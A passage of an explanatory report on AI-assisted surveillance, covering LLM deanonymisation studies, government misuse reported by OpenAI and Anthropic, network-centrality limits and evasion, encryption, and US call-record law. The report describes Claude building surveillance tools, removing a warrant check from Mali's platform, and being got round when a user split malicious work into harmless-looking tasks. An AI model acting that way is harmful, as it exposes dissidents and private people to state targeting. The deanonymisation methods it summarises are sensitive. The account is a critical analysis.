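This system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. At 99% precision, an older method that compares fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1% of the accounts. Extraction and search alone found 4.4%. Adding the last two stages, which resemble a careful person reading two profiles side by side, raised this to 45.1%.

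In a 2008 study, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews to identify the raters. This older method needed structured data. In 2009, they showed that the pattern of a person's ties can be enough to identify them in another social network. Language models extend this kind of matching to people who have left only ordinary writing.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (October 2026) reported a broader test. They generated 822 artificial interviews about using AI at work, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they asked 15 model versions to identify each person. The best five included the right name among their suggestions 47–48% of the time. Two of those five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a company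 cannot cut off someone who misuses them.

The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which guesses were right. For six of the versions that could search the web, 18–45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89–97% of the names marked as high-confidence.

These abilities have improved quickly. In a set of 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee, a small model from April 2025 identified 42% of the people, while a small model from July 2026 identified 95%.

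### Would it work on people who are hiding?

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high for typical users, because someone who links a forum account to their LinkedIn page is not trying to stay anonymous and has probably been careless about what they post. Recall was much lower when they split Reddit users' comments about films into two artificial accounts, one for a large film forum and one for smaller forums. At 99% precision, their system matched only 2.8% of the pairs. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of pairs with one film in common but 48.1% of pairs with ten or more, so people who write a lot are much easier to find.

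Real interviews were also harder to match to people than artificial ones. Wen and Li mostly used a smaller model to search for the people behind 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published. Repeated runs produced the same person for only 43 interviews (3.4%), and nobody can confirm that these matches are right.

Lermen and colleagues expect their system's precision to hold up better than its recall, because a cautious system should give no answer when it is unsure. The evidence for this is mixed. Their agent had a precision of 72%, not 90%, on 25 academics who posted on Reddit. In Wen and Li's test, 90% of the confident answers about professors were right, but only 48% of those about actors were. Professors have distinctive publications and university pages, whereas many actors can share a film credit. An agency that measured its error rate on one group could badly misjudge the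 rate for another.

As with SKYNET, precision also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of profiles that have a match. All 338 people in the first experiment had a LinkedIn page to find. Lermen and colleagues calculated that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. But they tested it on only about 5,000 profiles without a match. A single false match among these would have lowered the calculated precision far below 90%, so the result must rest on a confidence threshold that produced none. With no false matches in 5,000 profiles, the true false-match rate could still be up to about 0.06%. At that rate, a search of ten million profiles with 1,000 real matches would produce 90 correct names and about 6,000 wrong ones, a precision of 1.5%.

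### What 10,000 names would cost

Suppose an agency wants to identify the people behind 10,000 anonymous profiles. At the first experiment's costs and error rates, the AI would cost $10,000 to $40,000 and produce about 6,700 correct names and 740 wrong ones. A human investigator who needed three hours per profile and earned $30 an hour would cost $900,000 and take about 17 years.

This assumes that everyone in the group is as easy to find as the 338 Hacker News users. It also leaves out the cost of collecting the posts, building the system and checking the names.

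AI may already have made mapping and ranking people cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls 13-fold a year. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year once that level of performance is two years old. The tests covered mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none involved identifying people.

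Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. The quality-adjusted prices that AI companies charge for a given amount of text fell by about half each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models work through more text to solve each problem. Roodman and Bye's figure suits a buyer who needs only the same results and keeps switching to the cheapest model that can deliver them, while Zhu's may better reflect what buyers pay when they move to newer models.

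| Yearly change in price | Cost of 10,000 profiles after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold | $770–$3,100 | $60–$240 |
| Falls 4.7-fold | $2,100–$8,500 | $450–$1,800 |
| Falls by about half | $4,800–$19,000 | $2,300–$9,300 |
| No change | $10,000–$40,000 | $10,000–$40,000 |

For a government, the differences between these rows hardly matter. Chicago's police received $3.8 million in federal grants for their risk model, which would pay for 950,000 profiles even at $4 each. Careful checking would look expensive by comparison, because it would cost more than producing the results. The agency would have about 7,440 names without knowing which 740 were wrong. At $30 an hour, an officer who spent an hour on each name would cost about $220,000. At the 20 seconds per name that Israeli officers described for Lavender, one person could finish in 41 hours, but would probably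 miss many of the mistakes.

### Are data, staff and political will the real limits?

One might object that a lack of analysis never held governments back, so a better language model would not have changed these three cases. Taiwan's government managed with paper files and informers, Xinjiang's police had phone records and enough officials to knock on doors, and most of Chicago's district commanders did little with the names they received.

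The experiments partly support this objection, because access to data also limited the AI. In Wen and Li's study, the models named the right person 91% of the time once that person had appeared in their search results, but even the best version got the person into its results for only 53% of the interviews. Lermen and colleagues therefore suggest that websites restrict bulk collection of users' posts. A model also can't read ties that nobody has written down. The social workers who mapped friendships among homeless young people for the HIV trial spent a week or more on interviews, which would still have been necessary with AI.

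The objection is less convincing for data that is already public. Posts on Hacker News and Reddit have been open to everyone for years, and their authors were protected mainly by the hours a skilled person needed to identify each one. An agency that holds more reports than its staff can read is also limited by labor. Police in Ürümqi received over 400,000 reports from informers in two years. If reading and cross-checking each one took 15 minutes, that would be 100,000 hours of work, or more than 50 people working full time for a year.

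Staff shortages are partly shortages of people to read records, and AI can do some of that reading. AI can't make arrests, but it can free analysts for other work and give officers more names. The extra names don't help if officers were already ignoring the list, as in Chicago. They are dangerous where officers must act on every name or fill quotas, as some officials in Xinjiang had to.

Political will also depends partly on cost. The end of its federal grant may have helped to close Chicago's risk model, but a programme that cost a few thousand dollars would not have needed a grant. It would also need fewer people to agree to it. Some officials in Xinjiang stopped taking their checks seriously, and someone leaked the police files from Ürümqi. If a government replaces most of the people who read its data with software, it has fewer employees who could neglect their checks or leak files.

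## What have AI companies caught and refused?

When a government replaces its analysts with a commercial language model, the company that runs the model can see what officials ask for. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have banned users who apparently worked for governments and have published accounts of what those users wanted. The models refused some requests and carried out many others, and at least two of the users' operations went ahead without the models' help.

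Unlike the experiments on volunteers and artificial profiles, these accounts are evidence of real attempts, but they are a biased sample. A company sees only its own users, rarely learns what they do elsewhere, and chooses which cases to publish. It also has an interest in looking vigilant. OpenAI, for example, presents its bans as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments.

### Requests to ChatGPT

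OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that promoted a tool for monitoring social media. The tool was supposed to search platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram for political discussion about China, especially calls to attend human rights protests. The accounts used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the tool, help debug its code, and proofread claims that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. The tool ran on other companies' models, and its code mostly referred to a small version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI could not verify the claims in the pitches or find out whether anyone had deployed the code.

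OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and alert officials when people in that category travelled. This is record linkage against a watch list, which doesn't require mapping anyone's ties. OpenAI does not report a refusal. It says the user asked only for a general proposal, and that it could not confirm whether anyone had built the system.

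Another user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names. It may have withheld the names as much because they weren't public as because of any rule. A model that uses only public sources can still expose people, as Lermen and colleagues' experiment on Hacker News users showed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found a hashtag from the report on several platforms, mostly in posts with no responses.

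The user's other status reports described "cyber special operations" against Chinese dissidents at home and abroad. Staff profiled targets, impersonated them online, filed false complaints to get their accounts suspended, and pressured their families. One report claimed that a single province had 300 operators working on this, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams had also reportedly tried two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

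If those figures are right, AI had not replaced the workforce. The results also look modest for so much labour. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI matched several of the claims to real websites and posts, but it could not confirm which models the teams had used or check what they did offline. Officials writing to their superiors also have a reason to exaggerate.

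OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is mainly about fake social media accounts. But one group of users also asked for a system that would scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send officials risk alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and did not suggest how to collect it. The users wrote like people who worked in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution employed them.

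### Surveillance systems built with Claude

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) judged that the Chinese surveillance requests came from individuals rather than from institutions that had adopted ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more organised use. One Chinese state security bureau had Claude write a manual on using AI for surveillance. The reports cover different companies' users, so the contrast is only weak evidence of a trend.

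Claude's refusals were inconsistent, as five of the cases show.

| User | What Claude did | What Claude refused |
|---|---|---|
| China-based recruiter seeking informants on armed Uyghurs in Syria | Linked accounts across platforms, mapped networks, profiled people and drafted messages in Syrian Arabic | Covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas |
| User at a Chinese police academy | Produced guidance naming 10 private citizens for interrogation, monitoring or interception | The first version of the request |
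| Two Iranian security units | Wrote surveillance software and analysed opposition accounts | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda |
| Iranian malware developer | Wrote components when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks | Nine out of ten openly malicious requests |
| Consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Did most of the engineering for a national phone surveillance platform | Anthropic reports no refusals |

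One of the Iranian units came closest to the network targeting this report covers. It ran a social network analysis on 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Anthropic does not say whether the analysis used centrality or what happened to the people behind the accounts. Both units fed information into a case-management system. Each person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action".

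The recruiter instead used social ties to put pressure on people. Claude helped profile people who were short of money or separated from their families, and the recruiter singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only China's domestic security services could use that kind of leverage.

In Mali, Claude reduced the need for programmers more than the need for people to read surveillance material. A single consultant used it to build Lakana 360, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three national mobile networks. The system can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings, and write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the requirement for a warrant before the system wrote a dossier. A model running on the agency's own computers wrote the dossiers, so banning the consultant's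 account did not stop the agency from deploying the platform.

Anthropic also says that a Chinese religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. That would take far less labour than OpenAI's February case, which involved hundreds of operators. But Anthropic doesn't give the earlier staff numbers or any measure of the investigations' accuracy. The jobs also differ, since a model can summarise articles about a cardinal much more easily than it can run thousands of fake accounts or put up posters near a critic's family home. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI has made surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

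### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI cited a rule against "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals" when it banned the "Peer Review" accounts, Axios reported. Anthropic's threat report describes a ban on surveillance and profiling without consent, which covers scoring activists, journalists and dissidents or compiling dossiers on them. Its guidance on AI agents, *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, also prohibits tracking people's online activity or movements without notice or consent.

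Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* says the company also restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by law enforcement. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective November 12, also covers customers who use Claude through another company's cloud service. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, with new examples that draw on the past year's surveillance cases.

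"Unauthorized" and "without consent" are different tests. A police force with a warrant could argue that its monitoring is authorised, although the target has not consented. Health researchers who map friendships to choose peer leaders meet a condition closer to consent than to authorisation.

Neither test is easy to apply within a conversation. A request to find the people with the highest betweenness in a table of ties looks the same whether it comes from an HIV programme or a secret police force, and either could replace the names with numbers. OpenAI calls such ambiguous requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single messages.

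### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has lost far more by setting limits on the US government's use of Claude than by banning users in China or Iran, whom its rules already exclude. It signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, but they later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

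The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Anthropic argued that this was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. It sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations.

The courts reached opposite results on the two designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems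 a security risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

The rulings concern the department's power to exclude a supplier, not whether mass surveillance is lawful. A demand for all lawful uses also doesn't show that the Pentagon planned this use.

Each side has a reasonable case. Voters can replace a government that abuses surveillance but not a company's managers, and an army has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that might forbid a lawful operation. But a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" adds no protection where the law is weak or out of date. A law written when mapping a protest movement took a team of analysts may permit far more surveillance once software can do it. A contractual limit could help until legislators update the law, but only if the government can't buy from a more permissive supplier.

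### What refusal and detection achieve

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a refusal can delay access to the newest abilities by about that long. It cannot delay access to abilities that open models already have, and these seem to be enough for much surveillance work. The "Peer Review" tool ran on a small Llama model, and Anthropic found no surveillance cases involving its newer model classes, Fable and Mythos. In Wen and Li's study, open-weight models were also among the best at naming anonymous interviewees.

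Refusal still makes this work harder. An agency that loses access to a commercial model has to find computers and staff to run its own, which may be worse at writing Syrian Arabic or building software. This hinders small contractors and poor governments most. But Mali's intelligence service managed to run a local model, and the Takaichi campaign went ahead within weeks. Refusing openly malicious requests mainly stops careless users when others can split forbidden work into pieces that look harmless.

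In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It traced the work to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, and found that the platform closely matched a leaked S2T brochure that journalists had described in 2023. The project was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. The company could restart with another model, but outsiders now know more about its product than a refusal alone would have revealed.

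Refusing a user can also make later misuse harder to detect. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards created too much friction, and a company can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI learned what happened only because the user came back after the refusal. This doesn't justify helping a suspicious user in order to keep watching them. Anthropic detected the Mali project only after Claude had helped to build a system that the ban could not switch off.

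Neither company can count the operations it missed, so the share of this activity that they catch is unknown. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, but that total covers networks of all kinds, including scams and propaganda. The companies catch none of the activity of an agency that uses only local models.

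## Which technical barriers have held?

An agency that runs its own AI model still needs data on who is in contact with whom. That data may be incomplete or wrong, the people the agency is looking for may disguise their position in the network, and the companies that carry their messages may have no contact records to hand over. The last barrier has held best, because officials with valid legal orders have received no contacts at all. Bad data makes a centrality ranking less accurate but has rarely stopped anyone from acting on one. The evidence that leaders can disguise themselves comes from simulations.

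### Missing people

In *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested how much of the benefit of targeted vaccination survives when part of the network is unknown. They generated networks of 1,000 people, modelled on a study of drug injectors, sex workers and others at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs. They hid some of the people at random, used the rest of the network to choose whom to immunise, and simulated an epidemic in the full network. The hidden people could still catch and spread the infection, but they could not be ranked for immunisation.

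The table shows the average share of people infected when the planner immunised those with the most ties. With no immunisation, it was 58%.

| Share immunised | Infected, with a complete map | Infected, with 80% of people missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 50% |
| 15% | 11% | 42% |

Even with 80% of people missing, every targeted method beat random choice. Vaccinating named acquaintances began to outperform the rankings when between 40% and 80% of people were missing, depending on how many people the planner could immunise. One version of that method added each named acquaintance to the list of people to question, so the campaign found missing people as it went. It often did as well as a version that started with a complete list. Targeting helped less in networks modelled on school friendships, which have few hubs. With 40% of people missing and 10% immunised, choosing by degree beat random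 choice by 5 percentage points in those networks, compared with 13 in the Colorado Springs networks.

Missing data is a bigger problem for anyone trying to break up a network. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, tested this on four real networks, drawn mostly from court evidence: a London youth gang, a group from the 'Ndrangheta mafia, a New York cocaine ring and the 2004 Madrid train bombers. They hid people at random, ranked the rest by nine methods, and measured how quickly removing the top-ranked people shrank the largest connected piece. Hiding 20% of the people severely weakened even the leading methods. Breaking up the London gang or the 'Ndrangheta group required almost complete knowledge of who was in it.

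The two studies are compatible. A vaccination campaign gains something from every hub it reaches, but a criminal network can stay connected if police don't know about even a few of the people who hold it together, and so can't arrest them. In the kite network, hiding two of the ten people at random would hide Heather one time in five.

Secretive groups are the worst case because their most important members have the strongest reason to stay out of the records, so the gaps are not random. Rosenblatt and colleagues hid people at random, and Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt also studied random errors in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006). Rosenblatt and colleagues warn that betweenness may fail when the network is small and the missing people are central, as in a covert group.

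Covert networks also tend to have few ties, and Martin (2020) found that centralities are often more robust where people have more ties on average. Reed's map of Saddam Hussein's network had only about two ties per person. In Taiwan's communist underground, most members knew only their recruiter and their own recruits, so leaving one recruiter off the map would have disconnected a whole branch. According to Yeung and colleagues, corruption or poor judgement can also lead investigators to overlook intelligence on small groups.

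Governments have acted despite these barriers. Chicago's police scored people using only the ties that arrests had recorded, and American officers in Iraq started with a faulty blacklist. Gaps in the records protect a leader who is missing from them, but they can endanger less important people who are recorded, because those people move up the ranking in the leader's place. Even complete records would not solve the problem of rare targets, as SKYNET's false alarms showed.

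### False ties and mistaken identities

False ties hindered targeting less than people missing from the data did in Yeung and colleagues' simulations. One wrong tie per person made little difference. More than one made the New York cocaine ring noticeably harder to break up but hardly affected the London gang. However, the simulations placed these errors at random, and a single error in the wrong place can change the whole analysis.

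Suppose an analyst's software mistakenly merges the records of Jane and Carol, perhaps because they once used the same phone. The merged record has ties to Andre, Diane, Fernando and Ike. Ike now seems to have a second route into the cluster, so removing Heather no longer splits the network on the map. The table gives the betweenness scores before and after the merge, calculated from the ties listed by NetworkX.

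| Person | Correct map | Jane merged into Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Diane | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Garth | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Carol | 0 | 0.13 |
| Fernando | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Heather | 0.39 | 0.08 |

An agency that trusted the second map would remove Diane, which would disconnect nobody in the real network. The mistake also spreads suspicion. If Jane is the seed, chaining outward from her correct record reaches one person at the first hop and everybody by the fourth. Chaining from the merged record reaches four people at the first hop and everyone else at the second, and Carol becomes the main suspect although she has never met Ike.

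The opposite mistake is to record one person as two. If the reports that mention Ike refer to Heather only by a nickname, she appears on the map twice and the network splits into two disconnected parts. Neither of her records lies between any two other people, so her betweenness, which is the highest on the correct map, drops to zero.

Language models make both kinds of mistake, as the tests on social registers and smuggling cases showed, but they can also fill gaps by reading files that nobody had time for. GPT-5.4 found 70% of the relations in one test. If its misses were independent, it would miss all three of Heather's ties, and therefore Heather herself, only 2.7% of the time. But it would miss her tie to Ike 30% of the time, and that omission alone would also reduce her betweenness to zero on an otherwise correct map.

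AI therefore weakens this barrier only where the ties are already written down. Better text analysis doesn't help find ties that nobody has recorded, such as most friendships in a careful underground group.

### Disguising a leader

People can also make a map misleading on purpose. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, asked whether a leader could look less central without losing influence. They proved that finding the best way to lower one's closeness or betweenness is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large network. But a simple rule, which they called "Remove One, Add Many", worked well without finding the best solution:

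1. The leader cuts the tie to their best-connected contact.
2. The leader introduces that contact to some of the leader's other contacts, starting with those who have the fewest ties.

The introductions give the leader indirect routes to the lost contact and raise other people's scores. In the kite, Diane could cut her tie to Fernando and introduce him to Beverley and Ed, the only two of her contacts he doesn't know. Fernando would then come first with six ties, and Diane would drop from six ties to five, sharing second place with Beverley and Garth. She could still reach Fernando through any of her five remaining contacts.

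Waniek and colleagues tested the rule on the networks behind the September 11, Bali and Madrid attacks, on parts of three social media networks and on artificial networks. Applying it repeatedly pushed the leader steadily down the rankings, and very few changes disguised Mohamed Atta's leading position among the September 11 hijackers. They measured influence by simulating how far an idea would spread from the leader. With four changes in each round, the leader kept or gained influence in four of the six cases they present.

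The study doesn't show that any real group has done this, and it would be harder in practice. Ending a friendship on Facebook changes Facebook's records, but an agency with phone records will still see the tie if the two people keep calling each other. If they stop talking, the leader has to pass messages through people who may be less reliable. The trick also shifts attention to someone else, here Fernando.

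The first study assumed that the analyst didn't expect any deception. Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*, treated the problem as a game in which the analyst chooses a measure, or a mixture of them, and the leader responds to that choice. When the analyst cared only about identifying the leader, the best measure depended on the network:

- **Scale-free networks:** Degree was hardest to fool, because a big hub has too many ties to hide.
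- **Small-world networks:** Eigenvector centrality was hardest to fool. It was also the best choice for the September 11 and Madrid networks.
- **The Bali network:** Degree and betweenness worked best, possibly because the leader was the only link between two parts of the group.

In a second version of the game, the analyst also wanted to limit the leader's influence. The choice of centrality measure then made less than 1% difference to the analyst's result, while the leader's result depended heavily on which ties they changed. In both versions, the analyst had a complete map of the network apart from the leader's changes, and real investigators rarely have a map that complete.

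*Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures* (2023) extends this work to measures that score a whole group instead of one person. In *A Fast Algorithm for Moderating Critical Nodes via Edge Removal*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) present a program that chooses which ties to cut to make one person less central, mainly to slow the spread of rumours. It can handle networks of more than a million people in a few hours on an ordinary computer. In a network of 62 dolphins, none of the ten most useful ties to cut belonged to the target. The best disguise may therefore require a map of the whole network and control over strangers' ties, which a social media company has but a dissident does not.

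Cutting and adding ties can also make a group harder to break up, but this takes much more work than lowering one person's rank. Yeung and colleagues found a large effect in centralised networks only after about eight rounds of six changes each. That is up to 48 changes, and the New York cocaine ring started with only 40 ties. One or two rounds had no effect, and groups that were already decentralised gained almost nothing however many rounds they made.

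Capable AI probably makes this kind of disguise less useful. A centrality score depends only on the pattern of ties, but a model that can read a group's messages might identify who gives the instructions, even if that person has few contacts. Waniek and colleagues had already advised security agencies to use tools that account for what the ties mean. Such analysis requires access to the messages, which encryption can prevent.

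### Encryption and records that nobody keeps

End-to-end encryption lets only the devices at each end of a conversation read the messages, which keeps their content from the company that carries them. But it does not by itself hide who wrote to whom, when, how often or from where. Those records are all an analyst needs to draw a network, so a company could encrypt every message and still hand over a complete map of its users' contacts.

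Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit, also tries not to hold metadata. In a legal reply, Signal (2021) stated that it has no access to its users' contacts, group membership or "social graphs", the industry's term for networks of ties. It keeps the time each account was created and the date it last connected.

Officials have repeatedly asked Signal for more data than it has. The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016) describes an FBI request for names, addresses, phone numbers, e-mail addresses, payment methods and internet connection records, which an ordinary service might hold. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight published cases between 2016 and November 2026, three of which show how little the company could provide.

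| Grand jury request | Asked about | What Signal had |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2016 | Two users | Only registration and last connection dates |
| Washington, D.C., 2025 | 37 phone numbers | Creation and last connection times for six accounts |
| Washington, D.C., October 2026 | Four phone numbers | Creation time and last connection date for one account |

Signal (2026) reports that in the 2025 case, seven of the numbers had no account and another 24 had no relevant data for the period. The prosecutors had asked only for account creation and connection times. Signal took the narrow request as a sign that officials increasingly know how little data it holds.

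These cases are strong evidence that the barrier works, because Signal had to answer legal orders and published the documents. None of its answers contained a tie between two people, so contact chaining could not start from them. But there may be other, unpublished cases, since courts can forbid a company to mention a request, as the order in the 2025 case originally did for a year. The documents also do not show that the investigations failed. The prosecutors already had 37 phone numbers when they approached Signal, so they must have had another source.

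The more a company knows about its users, the more a court can make it disclose. In November 2026, four social media users sued the US government over grand jury subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta for information identifying them. Marx (2026), in *Lawsuit says feds are abusing the grand jury process*, describes the targets as anonymous critics of immigration enforcement. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), which gives the plaintiffs' side, calls the investigation retaliation for political speech. Posts and many of the ties between users are already public on such platforms, so an investigator may lack only a user's real name, which the company may be able to supply.

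AI has also strengthened encryption. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had written computer-checked proofs for the code that secures Signal's one-to-one chats. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) explains that the proofs cover how two phones set up a conversation and update its keys, but not group chats, key generation or Signal's servers. The fuller Chinese version, *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票* (2026), reports that the agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof and five people completed the work in four weeks. The proofs hold even if an attacker controls the network and the servers. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

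The proofs cover the content of messages but not who is in contact with whom. Keeping those contacts private depends on Signal continuing not to collect records of them. Exposure notification relied on the same principle during the pandemic. Better AI doesn't weaken this protection, because a model can't extract ties from records that were never collected.

### Going around the company

Officials can often get the same information elsewhere. Anyone who unlocks a seized phone can read the messages and contacts stored on it, even if the messages were encrypted in transit. An informer in a chat group sees what every other member sees. Data brokers sell location records gathered by ordinary apps, and these records can show that two phones were often in the same place, whichever messaging service their owners use. Mobile networks hold similar records, which Mali's surveillance platform uses.

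These methods usually take more effort per person than asking one company for everybody's contacts. But a group is only as well protected as its least careful member. Suppose police seize 1% of the phones in a city at random. The chance that they get at least one phone from a chat group of 50 people is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

One member's phone is enough to reveal the group's membership list and that member's other contacts. Police in Ürümqi collected millions of phone contacts without help from a foreign messaging company.

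AI makes each seized phone more useful. Police in Ürümqi searched phones partly by comparing files with a list of forbidden ones. A language model could instead read years of conversations on each phone and list the people mentioned, including some who never used the app. Police would still have to obtain the phones, and most countries' laws set some limits on when they may do so.

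## Which laws and courts have held?

Laws and courts have ended some mass collection of contact data, but agencies have usually kept a narrower version or found another source. The clearest success is the US ban on collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The NSA also ended the smaller programme that followed, though Congress had not forbidden it, because the data was unreliable and gave investigators almost no new information.

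Knowing what a law forbade is therefore not enough, so the table also covers whether the practice stopped, what stopped it and what replaced it.

| Practice | What the rules forbade | Did it stop? | What stopped it | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA collection of US call records in bulk | Collection not tied to a particular phone or account | Yes, in 2015 | A leak, then a court ruling and a new law | Collection within two hops of an approved number |
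| The two-hop programme | Nothing, since the law allowed it | Yes, in 2019 | Bad data, low value and cost | Subpoenas and the NSA's other sources |
| Police demands for phone location records | Unreasonable searches, which usually means searches without a warrant | Partly | Supreme Court rulings in 2018 and 2026 | Warrants, and purchases from data brokers |
| Automated police data analysis in Hesse, Germany | Broad analysis without an identifiable danger | No | | The same kind of analysis under a revised law |
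| NSA collection under Section 702 | Nothing yet, though the law lapsed in June 2026 | No | | A court certification that outlasts the law |

### The end of bulk collection

The fullest account of the two phone programmes is the *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

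Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after September 11, 2001, expanded the government's power to demand business records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which hears surveillance applications in secret, then let the NSA use that power to collect virtually all the call records of certain American phone companies, which delivered them daily. Each record included the two phone numbers and the time and length of the call, but not what anyone said.

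Before an analyst could search the database from a phone number, called a seed, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with a listed terrorist group. The analyst could then retrieve records for everyone within three hops, potentially about a million people per seed.

Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in June 2013. In January 2014 the board reported that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and that the programme had made no concrete difference to the investigation of any terrorist threat to the United States. President Obama cut the chain to two hops and required a judge to approve each seed, but the NSA kept receiving the same records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Section 215 allowed. A few weeks later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection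 under that section.

The law held in this case. Officials had defended the programme and would probably have kept it without the law. Some members of the board later argued in a separate statement that strict statutes are not always the best safeguard, and noted that the president had ordered significant changes before Congress acted (PCLOB). But those changes followed the leak and limited only what analysts could look at, not what the NSA collected.

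### Two hops, 434 million records

The sponsors of the 2015 law also created a new power to collect call records within two hops of a suspect. POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* describes this as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support. The new programme left most records with the phone companies and worked like this:

1. The government showed the FISA court reasonable grounds to suspect that a phone number was associated with international terrorism.
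2. The NSA searched the records it already held for numbers in direct contact with that seed.
3. It sent the seed and these contacts to the phone companies, which returned the call records they had for each.
4. NSA software checked that the records were in the right format, then sent any newly found contacts of the seed to the other companies.
5. The companies kept sending new records until the order expired, which could take up to 180 days.

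In 2018, the court issued 14 orders. The NSA received more than 434 million records, some of them duplicates, involving 19 million phone numbers. According to the trade publication FCW, the orders covered only 11 targets, an average of about 1.7 million numbers per target.

If no contacts overlapped, each number would need about 1,300 contacts for a two-hop chain to reach that many. Few people have so many contacts, but a bank or a pharmacy may have thousands of callers. If a suspect rings one, everyone else who has rung it is two hops from the suspect. Chains of contacts tend to reach such hubs, as the friendship paradox implies.

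Errors spread in the same way. One phone company sent records that listed the wrong number for the person called. The NSA's software could check a number's format but not whether the call had taken place, so it accepted the wrong numbers as the suspect's contacts and requested their call records too.

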